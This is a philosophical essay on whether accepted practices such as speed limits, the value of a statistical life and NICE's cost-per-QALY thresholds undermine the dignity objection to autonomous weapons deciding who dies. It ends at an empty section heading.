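# Do triage rules, health rationing, speed limits and sentencing rules undercut the dignity objection to machines deciding who dies?

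## The dignity objection and the charge that it proves too much

The dignity objection is the claim that a machine deciding who lives or dies wrongs the person affected, however accurate the machine is. Most of the literature on it concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Critics reply that societies already let formulas settle matters of life and death, in speed limits, health budgets, intensive care wards, organ waiting lists and criminal sentences, and that few people think all these practices violate human dignity. If the objection rules out machine decisions, they argue, it rules out these practices too. It therefore proves too much, meaning that it leads to a conclusion its own supporters reject.

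### Heyns and Human Rights Watch

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns gave the objection its best-known wording. In 2013, as the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he called on states to suspend the development and use of autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he separated the question of whether machines can pick targets as lawfully as soldiers do ("Can they do it?") from the question of whether machines should hold the power of life and death at all ("Should they do it?"). He thought no degree of accuracy would settle the second question.

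Heyns called a killing of this kind "death by algorithm". He granted that machines might one day outperform people at targeting, and that a ban on full autonomy could then lead to more deaths. He still opposed full autonomy, and compared his position to the ban on torture, which human rights lawyers defend even where torture would save lives. He applied the claim to enemy combatants as well as to civilians hit by mistake. The laws of war generally let a soldier shoot an enemy combatant, but Heyns held that a machine acting on its own may not.

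Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the objection to policing. The organisation, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, argues that the process behind a killing can be wrong as well as its result, and that the dignity objection would stand even if the machines never made an error. Its reasons are that machines cannot value a human life, lack the compassion that holds people back from killing, and turn people into data points.

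Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, prefer the dignity objection to the complaint that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, partly for tactical reasons. Better technology could remove that complaint, and anyone who relies on it seems to accept machines that kill only soldiers. The intuition behind the dignity objection is also common. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Principled rejection of machines that kill on their own was linked to opposition to that use but had little to do with attitudes to military AI in general. Some of the unease may still be fear of malfunction, which is separate from the dignity objection.

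If the wrong lies in the process, the death itself may show no sign of it. Deane-Peter Baker, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), expects armed forces to prefer weapons that an operator can switch between remote control and autonomy. Outsiders could then rarely tell whether a given death had violated the victim's dignity. Baker concedes that an undetected wrong is still a wrong, as when a voyeur is never caught, but he finds such a wrong a strange basis for regulating war. This does not refute the dignity objection, but it means defenders need to explain exactly what the process does to the victim, since they cannot point to a visible injury.

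### Price and dignity

Their usual starting point is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant wrote that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while anything with dignity has no equivalent and has unconditional worth. Human beings have dignity because they can recognise universal moral principles and act on them, an ability Kant called autonomy. No one may therefore use a person merely as a means. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means but wrongs nobody, because the driver has agreed to the work and so is not used merely as a means.

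Whether respecting dignity means saving more people depends on what dignity is. In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader reads Kant as describing a status that limits how others may act, and finds the word "value" misleading for it. If dignity were instead a very large amount of value, two people would have twice as much as one, and saving more people would seem the obvious way to respect it. The dignity objection needs something like Bader's reading, since its defenders press it even against machines that would save lives.

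Kant's contrast does not by itself explain what is special about a machine. Ariadna Pop, in a 2018 post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), points out that any weapon that injures or kills people destroys their ability to make their own choices, so a rifle violates autonomy as much as a self-directing drone does. Pop found no satisfactory account of the difference. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* reaches a similar conclusion and suggests that a precise weapon that kills at once might even be preferable on grounds of dignity. Defenders of the objection have nevertheless offered several accounts, which need separate treatment because a reply that defeats one may not defeat another.

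### Four versions of the objection

The most common version of the objection is that machines reduce people to objects or data. Heyns wrote that algorithms reduce their targets to the 0's and 1's of digital code, and Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2023) describes people "processed as objects". The complaint extends well beyond war. In law, the "object formula" forbids treating a person as a mere object for other people's goals. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, apply it to software that sorts people into statistical groups to predict who will repay a loan or commit another crime.

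The reply is that people handle each other as data all the time, mostly without harm. A hospital chart reduces a patient to numbers in order to save the patient. Orwat and colleagues accept that human officials working from records also treat individuals as numbers. They think full automation is distinctive because usually no one considers anything further about the person. This concession shifts the objection from the use of data to what the decider leaves out. Heyns's wording also conflates describing people by a few measurements with regarding them as worthless except as tools. Regarding people that way does resemble slavery, as Heyns says, but describing them in numbers does not imply it.

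Another version of the objection concerns who decides. Machines lack "morality and mortality", in Heyns's words, and Human Rights Watch holds that whoever decides to take a life must understand its value and the significance of its loss. This version does not depend on how much the machine knows about the target. Critics reply that people did decide: engineers wrote the system, officials adopted it and a commander switched it on, and all of them knew what death is. Heyns conceded part of this, allowing that programming a weapon might count as enough human control if people keep a real chance to override it. The remaining dispute is over whether someone must understand the loss of life when officials adopt the system or at each killing. A hospital that ranks patients by formula faces the same question.

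Heyns also argued that all people are entitled to treatment according to their own merits. This requires individualised consideration, meaning that the decider must weigh facts about the person that the rule may not mention. He drew an analogy with the mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and no judge may consider whether a particular defendant should. He thought that people who program an autonomous weapon likewise decide to kill in the abstract, based on hypothetical facts.

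The laws of war pose a difficulty for the dignity objection, as Heyns himself noted. They let commanders target categories of people by status, without identifying individuals who pose an immediate threat. A uniformed soldier shot by a human sniper has had no hearing on the merits either. Zając (2020) adds in *No Right To Mercy* that a process which reliably matches the judgments of legal experts must be sensitive to the legally relevant facts, and so cannot be called arbitrary. This argument works well against the charge of arbitrariness but less well against a claim to a hearing, since a defendant convicted without one has a complaint even if the verdict is right.

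The dignity objection is also about mercy. Heyns wrote that someone facing a machine has no avenue, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity. As an example of the mercy that would be lost, he cited Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 had the chance to shoot down a damaged Allied B-17 bomber but escorted it to safety. Until now, a killing in war has required both that the law permit it and that a human being think it warranted, and a fully autonomous weapon would remove the second requirement.

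Critics can answer that the discretion which allows mercy also allows cruelty, and that nobody can plead with a long-range missile. Heyns conceded that many targets in modern war have no real chance of an appeal, but he was defending the possibility of one, however slight, which machines would eliminate. Zając, who sorts the dignity arguments in nearly the same way, judges the argument from mercy to be the only one that is both valid and not reducible to another kind of argument, but still finds it too weak to support a global ban. Its strength depends on why mercy matters. If mercy matters because it spares lives, those lives should be counted alongside the lives that accurate machines would save. If it matters because people should be able to hope for mercy whether or not they receive it, counting lives won't measure what is lost.

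### The consistency argument

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) briefly gives the critics' reply that people already delegate many life-and-death decisions to automated systems, such as air defence networks, and that insisting on human control might preserve moral purity while permitting greater harm. Saxton, in Lawfare (2016), finds the same kind of dilemma in civilian autonomous systems. The argument, applied to a single practice and a single feature, runs as follows.

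1. An accepted practice has feature F.
2. The practice is permissible.
3. If F violated human dignity, the practice would not be permissible.
4. Therefore F does not violate human dignity.

The argument is valid, so nobody can consistently accept its three premises and deny its conclusion. Suppose the practice is triage by score and F is "a formula ranks people without hearing them". Anyone who accepts both triage by score and the third premise can no longer object to an autonomous weapon on that ground, though they can still object on others. F differs between versions of the objection, so a critic who refutes the version about handling people as data has not refuted the version about mercy. Much of the debate goes wrong here, because one side answers a version that the other did not mean.

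Defenders have two main replies. They can deny the first premise by arguing that the practice does not share F. Heyns did this with self-driving cars, arguing that a car may kill a pedestrian but its makers design it to avoid such harm, whereas the makers of a weapon design it to inflict deadly force. Any two practices differ somehow, so a defender who takes this route must also explain why the difference bears on dignity and test that explanation against other cases.

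They can instead deny the second premise and condemn the practice along with the machine. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sets out both routes as they apply to weapons. Someone who thinks that all war violates dignity, or that every weapon causing extreme suffering does, will count autonomous weapons as one violation among many. Someone who thinks that death by algorithm violates dignity in a distinct way must explain what sets it apart. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons violate human dignity but are not unique in doing so. She supports a ban, mainly on the grounds that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants or understand what people are doing.

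The third premise is less secure than it looks, because a defender of the dignity objection might say that F does violate dignity but that a large enough benefit can make it permissible. This reply saves the objection but weakens it, because the benefits of a sufficiently accurate machine could then justify its use too. Heyns would have rejected the reply, since he denied that the lives a machine might save simply outweigh considerations of dignity.

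The main problem, though, is the second premise, that the practice is permissible. Often the only evidence for this is that people tolerate the practice, and people have tolerated practices that were wrong, such as slavery. Sharkey notes that slavery goes back to the ancient civilisations of Mesopotamia, India, China and Greece, and that people have seen it as an affront to human dignity only since the nineteenth century. An Athenian could have argued that slavery treats people as property, that slavery is permissible, and that treating people as property therefore violates nobody's dignity. That argument has the same form, and its conclusion is false. Acceptance is poor evidence that a practice is permissible when hardly anyone has examined it, and better evidence when the people it burdens know about it and have had a chance to challenge it.

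Comparisons with existing practice can also support the dignity objection. Heyns started from the mandatory death penalty, which human rights lawyers widely condemn, and argued that machines sharing its central feature are wrong too. A critic of the objection who starts from speed limits and a defender who starts from mandatory executions are both arguing from consistency, but they disagree about which practice to treat as settled.

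### Stages, persons and an invented example

Many of these disagreements depend on when a decision happens and whom it affects. A government, hospital or army first adopts a rule or system for a whole population (the policy stage), and that rule or system then determines what happens to one person (the application stage). A statistical life is one expected death in a population, when nobody can say in advance whose it will be. An identified person is a particular individual whom the decider knows, or whom the procedure picks out, at the time of the decision. Policies mostly concern statistical lives and applications mostly concern identified persons, but there are exceptions. If a programmer loads one commander's face into a drone, the target is identified before launch, so Heyns treated the choice of target as the programmer's.

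The kind of rule matters too. A rule is mechanical if fixed inputs determine the result, leaving no room for judgment when someone applies it. A written rule has criteria that people chose and stated in words or a short formula. It may be mechanical ("no faster than 50 km/h") or not ("no faster than is reasonable"). A learned model is a decision procedure whose weights come from fitting it to data, so nobody chose them one by one. If a practice lets a written rule decide, it therefore doesn't follow that it would let a learned model decide.

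Suppose some authority makes many life-and-death decisions each year in a population of one million. Human deciders would wrongly kill 100 people, while a machine would wrongly kill 40. "Wrongly" means that the authority's own rules should have protected the person. The figures are invented, and the case has no particular setting.

At the policy stage, the machine looks like the plain choice if the risk falls evenly. Each person's yearly chance of a wrongful death drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000, so everyone has reason to agree to the change. Philosophers call this an ex ante justification because it appeals to each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. But Human Rights Watch warns that biased training data could concentrate a machine's errors on particular groups. If a minority of 100,000 people would suffer 10 of the 100 deaths under human deciders and 20 of the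 40 under the machine, the total would fall by 60 while the minority's risk doubled, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Their prospects would then give them no reason to agree.

An ex post justification has to satisfy the people the policy turned out to harm. Suppose human deciders would kill 100 people and the machine would kill 40, 25 of whom the humans would also have killed. The machine then saves 75 people but kills 15 whom the humans would have spared, and the families of those 15 may not care much that the total fell. Keeping the human deciders would not avoid the problem, because 75 other families would then have the same kind of grievance.

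A defender of the dignity objection can accept all this arithmetic and still reject the machine. On that view, each of the 40 suffers a wrong, in addition to death, that none of the 100 would have suffered at human hands. So does everyone the machine kills within the rules, and the count omits those people. It also omits anyone whom the rules allowed a human to kill but whom the human would have spared. The critic will ask why this wrong is grave enough to justify 60 extra deaths, and whether the defender also finds it in practices that nobody proposes to abolish.

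These practices range from anonymous risk to deliberate killing. Speed limits expose a whole population to danger without picking out a victim. Health budgets withhold treatments from groups of patients, some of whom already have a diagnosis and a doctor. Intensive care triage and organ allocation apply a rule to an individual patient, though the illness causes the death. Germany's ruling on hijacked aircraft and its rules for self-driving cars concern killing some people to save others. Under a mandatory death sentence, the state deliberately kills a particular person by a rule fixed beforehand, and weapons such as landmines are designed to kill without any judge involved. The closer a practice is to deliberate killing, the more it resembles an autonomous weapon and the more its acceptance would help the critics, but the harder it is to take that acceptance for granted.

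## Speed limits and the price put on a statistical life

When a speed limit is higher, people arrive sooner but more of them die in crashes. Legislators can estimate how many deaths a given limit will cause but not who will die, so the victims are statistical lives. Setting speed limits troubles people less than any other practice that critics of the dignity objection cite.

### The 1987 increase in the United States

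In 1974 the US Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987 it allowed states to raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates, the major highways outside cities, and forty states did so at once. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, used this change to estimate the trade those states had been willing to make between travel time and deaths. According to their companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), 21 of the forty states had usable records of actual speeds. They compared these 21 states with seven that kept the old limit, and with urban interstates and smaller rural highways, where Congress did not allow 65 mph.

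They needed the change in the law because a plain comparison of speeds and deaths shows almost no relationship. Drivers slow down in bad weather and on dangerous roads, which hides the effect of speed. The new limit made people drive faster for a reason unrelated to how safe the road was that day.

Speeds rose by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, which takes roughly five minutes off a two-hour drive. The fatality rate rose by about 35%. Drivers saved around 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage in those states, $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. The 125,000 hours come to a little over 14 years, so a victim with forty years left to live lost far more time than all the drivers together gained.

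The $1.54 million is an upper bound on the price the states put on a death. A state that accepted the trade must have thought the time saved was worth at least as much as the life, and might have accepted less time saved per death. This reasoning assumes that legislators knew the likely death toll and acted on what ordinary drivers wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone defend both assumptions. They cite a widely circulated 1984 report on the effects of the 55 mph limit and note that none of the states later reversed its decision.

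The figure is also rough. The 2002 working paper put the sampling error at about a third of the total, and its estimates for single states ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, a spread that chance alone could produce. The effect on deaths is disputed too. According to *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, evaluations of the change looked only at the faster roads. Deaths across a whole state might have fallen, because police freed from enforcing 55 mph could patrol elsewhere and faster interstates could draw drivers away from more dangerous roads. Later data give little reason to expect faster travel without more deaths, at least on the fast roads themselves. Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, found that between 1993 and 2017 a 5 mph rise in a state's maximum limit was associated with an 8.5% higher fatality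 rate on interstates and freeways.

### From a small risk to a price

Economists express such trades as the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum used in policy for preventing one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the VSL is $10 million. Governments use the figure to decide whether a crash barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost, and many health systems use a price per year of life in a similar way.

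The VSL describes what people will pay for small changes in small risks. It cannot be scaled up to a price for a person, although its name may suggest one. Nobody in the example has agreed to die for $10 million, and most people would not accept certain death for any sum.

This partly answers the worry that a VSL gives people a price in Kant's sense, meaning that something else could replace them. Paying for a barrier does not treat anyone as replaceable. But if officials don't build the barrier because it would cost $12 million for each death prevented, somebody will probably die as a result, and it would be evasive to tell that person's family that only risks were traded. A defender of the VSL has to argue that such trades are sometimes justified.

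### Norcross on deaths and conveniences

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, used speed limits to answer critics of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their results are. Consequentialists seem committed to saying that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of mild headaches, a conclusion most people find repugnant. Norcross defended it by replying that nearly everyone already accepts something similar. A national limit of 50 mph would save many American lives each year, with inconvenience as the only drawback, and hardly anyone thinks the country is morally obliged to impose it.

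Anyone who condemns the killing but accepts the traffic deaths has to find a difference that matters. Norcross examines eight candidates and rejects them all. The most obvious is that nobody can identify the victims of a higher limit, even afterwards. He imagines a governor who learns that a disaster in New York has left a handful of survivors. Rounding them up, recording their names and killing them would be monstrous, and dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city so that no one ever found out who they were would be no better. A further objection is that there may be no fact about who would have lived under a lower limit. Norcross replies with a case in which a truly random device is about to spare one of two condemned prisoners. An official unplugs it and both die. The official has done something as bad as killing one person, even though there is no fact about which prisoner would have lived.

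Other candidates are based on consent. People vote for the governments that set speed limits, benefit from fast roads, and choose to drive. Norcross points out that only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, that children also die on the roads, and that many adults can reach a shop or a doctor only by car. Faster driving also burns more fuel, and the pollution can kill people who never go near a highway.

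The remaining candidates are about what the agent does. One is that raising a limit makes deaths very likely but not certain. Norcross thinks this cannot matter much, because shooting at someone who has a small chance of survival is hardly better than shooting at someone who has none. Two more promising candidates are that whoever sets a speed limit neither kills anyone nor intends anyone's death. Norcross grants for the sake of argument that these distinctions matter, but says they would have to matter absolutely, so that killing one person was worse than letting any number die. He thinks this is plainly false, because if a bomb will destroy all life on Earth unless Jane shoots Dick, who has wandered into range of its trigger, Jane should shoot.

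This last step doesn't follow, because the bomb case shows only that enough lives can outweigh a killing, not that enough headaches can. Someone could consistently hold that only harms of comparable seriousness may be weighed against deliberate killing, while small benefits may be weighed against small risks. Norcross has a reply in his last example. Fred is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for an outbreak of mild headaches when he passes a drowning baby. If he walks on, he neither kills the baby nor intends its death, yet walking on seems wrong however many headaches he would cure. So the distinction between killing and letting die cannot by itself explain why the speed limit is acceptable.

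In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross reached the same conclusion by considering risk. It seems better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would be expected to die. It also seems better that five million people each run that risk than that they all have a headache for a day, since people accept a small risk of death when they drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

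Some readers respond that we do have a duty to set the limit at 50 mph. Norcross answers that the same reasoning would then require 40 mph, then 30, and eventually the abolition of private cars, which few people will accept. If he is right, a society that lets people die for the sake of shorter journeys has weak grounds for rejecting a machine that would save lives without inconveniencing anyone.

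### Each driver's prospects

The main rival account of why fast roads are acceptable comes from contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this view, an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals can object, each on their own behalf, and their objections cannot be added together. A million people with headaches therefore have no stronger a case than one person with a headache, and one person's death outweighs them all. Contractualists can easily condemn Fred, but speed limits are harder for them to justify, because the person who dies on the road seems able to object just as strongly as the baby.

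In response, Johann Frick judges the objection by what each person could expect beforehand. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out Frick's central example. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives every child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If the government picks the riskier vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and each of them loses more than a child who loses the use of a leg.

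Frick asks what to choose for a single child, Ann, if her interests were all that mattered. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8 for certain and the risky one gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average, so she should have the risky one. The same calculation holds for every other child. Whatever happens afterwards, the government can tell each of them that it did what was best for them on the evidence it had, which is an ex ante justification. It could not say this about a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whom doctors could already name, since those children would have no prospect of gaining from it.

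Applied to roads, the argument is that each driver gains more from faster travel than they lose from the extra danger. Fred's case differs because the baby gains nothing from the cure and faces near-certain death. A rule can also raise questions that a single journey does not. James (2012), who also favours the ex ante view, notes in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that the risk of killing someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for the driver to consider, while a regulator responsible for thousands of such trips may have to consider it.

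Whether drivers gain is a question of fact, and it is not clear that they gained from the 1987 change. At one death for every 125,000 hours saved, a driver who saved ten hours a year took on an extra risk of death of about 1 in 12,500. Those ten hours were worth $123 at the average wage. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk would want about $800 to accept this one, and so would be worse off.

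Other people were harmed by higher speed limits without sharing in the time saved. In *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, van Benthem (2015) studied the increases of 1987 and 1996 in California, Oregon and Washington. Raising the limit by 10 mph increased fatal accidents by 34–60%, and pollution near the affected freeways was associated with a 9% higher rate of fetal deaths. He estimated the total social costs at two to seven times the benefits. Many drivers still gained, because others bore part of the harm. Faster driving benefited a driver who valued a statistical life at $6 million or less, but it benefited society as a whole only if the figure was at most $0.9–2 million. A family living beside the freeway without a car could expect a net loss even before the limit rose. One can reply that even this family benefits from the road system, which brings ambulances and food, but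 that is a good reason to have roads and only a weak one to raise the limit by 10 mph.

### The victims' objections

Under ex post justification, it doesn't matter that a victim's prospects were once good. If officials know that somebody will die, that person will have an objection to dying, and it is no weaker because officials don't know who it will be. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the dispute with air travel. Debris occasionally falls from planes and injures people on the ground, some of whom never fly. Each of them can object only to a tiny risk ex ante. But if the injury is judged ex post, someone's severe harm outweighs other people's convenience, and air travel should stop. People who reject the ex post view usually do so because the same reasoning would close most roads.

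Endörfer nevertheless thinks the ex ante view has the worse problem. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm to debris from a plane, which had a one-in-a-million chance of happening to him. If only prospects count, he was owed compensation only for that chance. If a fair payment for a lost arm is $1 million, he was owed one dollar. Most people think that a society that permits flying owes him compensation for the arm itself. Endörfer argues that the ex post view can explain this, and that it need not forbid so much once compensation is part of the arrangement. Compensation helps much less with deaths than with injuries, because the person with the strongest objection can no longer receive it.

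Rüger gives a different argument against the ex ante view, in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose between letting him shoot Zeta, whose box will not stop a bullet, and letting him shoot at the other 25, who will survive behind thicker glass but with scars that reduce each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists say that you should save Zeta. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view you should let one of them die. Rüger sees no reason why hiding who is in the weak box should make it permissible to let the villain kill that person.

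Frick's supporters can accept the result, because if every hostage would choose that gamble, respect for each of them may require taking it. The example is still awkward for them. If the permissibility of a death depends on who knows what, a government could make a policy easier to justify by choosing not to find out whom it would kill.

### Identified and statistical lives

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* describes how knowing who will die affects people's willingness to help. If a six-year-old girl needs money for an operation that would keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will send many small donations. If newspapers report that hospitals will decline without a new sales tax, causing a slight rise in preventable deaths, few people will react. Schelling did not conclude from this that the hospital deaths mattered less. He thought that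 for statistical lives it made sense to ask what people would pay to reduce their own risk, and this became the basis of the value of a statistical life (VSL).

Later studies cast doubt on the best-known experiment on the difference. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate part of a $5 payment to a charity. Those who read about a girl named Rokia gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about hunger in Africa. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found only a very small effect across the published studies. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the Rokia study with about 1,000 people and found no effect. These experiments concern names, photographs and small gifts, so they do not show how people would respond to a miner trapped underground.

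They also cannot show whether the contrast is a moral reason or a bias. Norcross considers it a bias. He compares a law ordering the execution of two people who will be picked at random tomorrow with one ordering the execution of two people who were picked at random a few minutes ago, and finds them equally bad. He is surely right about the laws, but both order the state to kill, and the contrast may matter more where a death is a side effect. In those cases, the important thing seems to be how the risk is shared. A thousand children who are certain to die can complain that a policy offers them nothing, whereas a million children who each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying cannot. So part of the ordinary reaction to identified victims is defensible, but not the part that depends on their names and faces, which add nothing to that complaint.

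### Two refusals to trade

Some governments have declined, at least officially, to trade lives for money or time. The Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, a policy whose long-term aim is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Claes Tingvall, one of its architects, wrote with Narelle Haworth in 1999 that life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits to society. They based speed limits on what the human body can survive: about 30 km/h where cars may hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where cars may hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where they may collide head-on. They accepted higher speeds only where the road's design, such as a barrier between the lanes, makes these collisions nearly impossible.

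Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to a little over 200 a year in the early 2020s, though they also fell in many other rich countries. Sweden still trades some lives for money and travel time. Its transport administration uses a VSL to compare projects, and Swedes drive at speeds that kill some of them. But Vision Zero changed the status of those deaths. Each one counts as a fault in the system that road designers still have to work on, even where cost-benefit analysis would justify no further spending.

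Some American statutes require regulators to remove significant risks, or to reduce them as far as an industry can manage, whether or not the benefits exceed the costs in money. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, defends these standards as expressing duties owed to separate persons, which a sum of everyone's welfare leaves out. The standards still allow some deaths, but they replace the price on a statistical life with a stricter requirement.

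In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, two pollutants that damage the lungs and heart. For decades it had estimated how many deaths a rule would prevent and multiplied that number by a value of a statistical life. It put no requirement in place of this valuation. The agency said the earlier estimates gave a false impression of precision. It did not claim that pricing lives was undignified, and it went on counting the costs to industry in dollars.

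Suppose a clean-air rule would cost $500 million a year and prevent 100 deaths. With a VSL of $10 million, its benefits come to $1 billion and the rule looks worthwhile. Without a VSL, the calculation shows a $500 million cost and a health benefit with no dollar value. Officials can still give the deaths great weight, but nothing obliges them to, and a company challenging the rule will point to the cost as the only dollar total. It is hard to see how removing the price shows people more respect when it may also make them less likely to get cleaner air. Anyone who objects to pricing lives on grounds of dignity should want a stronger duty to protect them, as in Sweden, which dropping the VSL does not create.

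### Why a speed limit is a weak precedent

Speed limits show that it is not always wrong to adopt a rule by calculation when the rule will lead to deaths. If it were, it would be wrong to open any road. People sometimes confuse the dignity objection with the claim that such rules are always wrong, but the objection is narrower, and speed limits mostly lack the features on which it is based.

At the application stage, officials enforce a speed limit against drivers, for example by fining the owner of a car that a camera records at 80 mph. Nobody applies the limit to the person who dies in a crash. No official or device scored her, compared her with others or selected her for death, so there was no point at which someone should have heard her case or might have shown her mercy. The limit was chosen by human legislators, who understood what death is. A defender of the dignity objection can therefore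 accept speed limits and reject autonomous weapons without contradiction.

Critics can fairly reply that approving an accurate machine is also a policy, and that its victims are just as unknown when it is approved. In the invented case of a million people, the machine cut each person's yearly risk of a wrongful death by 6 in 100,000. With a VSL of $10 million, that is worth $600 a year to each person, or $600 million altogether. If the risk falls evenly, everyone stands to gain, more clearly than drivers did in 1987. The same reasoning favours programming self-driving cars to reduce deaths. Someone who accepts ex ante justification for roads needs a reason to reject it for the machine.

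The reason would have to come from what happens after approval. Once in use, the machine picks out a particular person, whose prospects are no longer those of an average member of the public. Even philosophers who rely on prospects do not treat a lower risk as sufficient justification. Frick holds that when a policy works through several steps, each step must be justifiable to the people it affects, given what the decider will know by then. James considers a lottery that forces people into medical experiments to save millions of lives. Everyone's chance of survival might improve, but he thinks the real question is how much weight to give to a person's control over their own body.

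This defence explains why good prospects at the policy stage are not enough, but it doesn't yet explain why a machine's choice of victim would be worse than a person's. Human deciders in the invented case also pick out particular people, and they wrongly kill 60 more of them than the machine does. If each killing must be justifiable to the person killed, that requirement applies equally to human decisions.

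## Health budgets and the cost of a year of life

When a health service declines to pay for a drug, the patients who would have taken it are often already ill, and some have a doctor who wants to prescribe it. The victims of a speed limit, by contrast, can't be named before they crash. But health officials still decide about a group of patients, so refusing to fund a drug lies somewhere between imposing an anonymous risk and choosing between two people who need the same hospital bed.

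In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body set up in 1999, makes these decisions. If NICE recommends a new drug, the National Health Service (NHS) must normally pay for it within three months. If NICE does not recommend it, patients can rarely get the drug without paying themselves.

### How NICE prices a treatment

NICE compares treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they add. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, a year in poorer health usually counts as a fraction, and death counts as 0. Half a QALY could be six extra months in full health, or five years in which a patient's quality of life rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The quality-of-life values come from surveys in which members of the public judge how bad different states of health would be. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, the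 term dates from the early 1970s, and in 1977 researchers first proposed using the measure to compare costs.

Suppose a new drug costs £20,000 more per patient than existing care and adds half a QALY. It then costs £20,000 ÷ 0.5 = £40,000 per QALY. NICE compares this figure with a threshold range, which used to be £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) reports that in December 2025 NICE announced its first increase to the range, effective April 2026. The range is now £25,000 to £35,000, so the drug still looks too expensive.

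Severe illness can change the result. NICE's manual for its committees (2022, last updated in March 2026) gives extra weight to a drug's benefit if patients lose a great deal of health under existing care. Suppose people of the same age and sex can expect another 16 QALYs, while patients with the disease can expect 2. The patients lose 14 QALYs, or 87.5% of their remaining health. A loss of 12 to 18 QALYs, or of 85% to 95%, multiplies the benefit by 1.2, and a greater loss multiplies it by 1.7. Half a QALY therefore counts as 0.6, and the cost per QALY falls to about £33,300, inside the range.

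If these patients could expect only half a QALY, they would lose 97% of their remaining health. The committee uses whichever test gives the higher weight, so the multiplier would be 1.7 and the price about £23,500. Under the percentage test, a very old patient can qualify despite having few QALYs left to lose. Very rare diseases have a separate programme, where the threshold starts at £100,000 per QALY and can reach £300,000 if the drug adds a great deal of health.

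### What the committee decides

NICE does not automatically accept or refuse a drug based on its cost per QALY. A committee normally approves a drug that costs less than £25,000 per QALY unless it doubts the evidence. Above that, it also considers how certain the estimate is, whether the QALY misses some benefit of the drug, and how the drug would affect health inequalities. The higher the cost rises above £35,000, the stronger the case it needs. *NICE's new methods* describes committees going beyond the old range for severe diseases and innovative drugs so often that the exceptions became normal.

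Committees take evidence from doctors, patients and manufacturers, may consult the public on a draft, and publish their reasons. Organisations that took part then have 15 days to appeal. Under NICE's *Technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*, they can appeal only on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that was unreasonable given the evidence. The last ground is very narrow, because NICE takes "unreasonable" to mean obviously wrong, illogical or absurd. NICE applies a written rule with a good deal of human judgment, but the judgment is about a drug and its typical patients.

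Ministers now control the threshold, so voters at least know whom to hold responsible for it. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the government gave itself the power to set the threshold and removed NICE's duty to consult on the resulting changes. Of 203 people and organisations who responded to the proposals, 76% opposed removing that duty, and many feared political interference. The Department replied that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that this is a matter for an elected government.

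### Patients who claim to be exceptions

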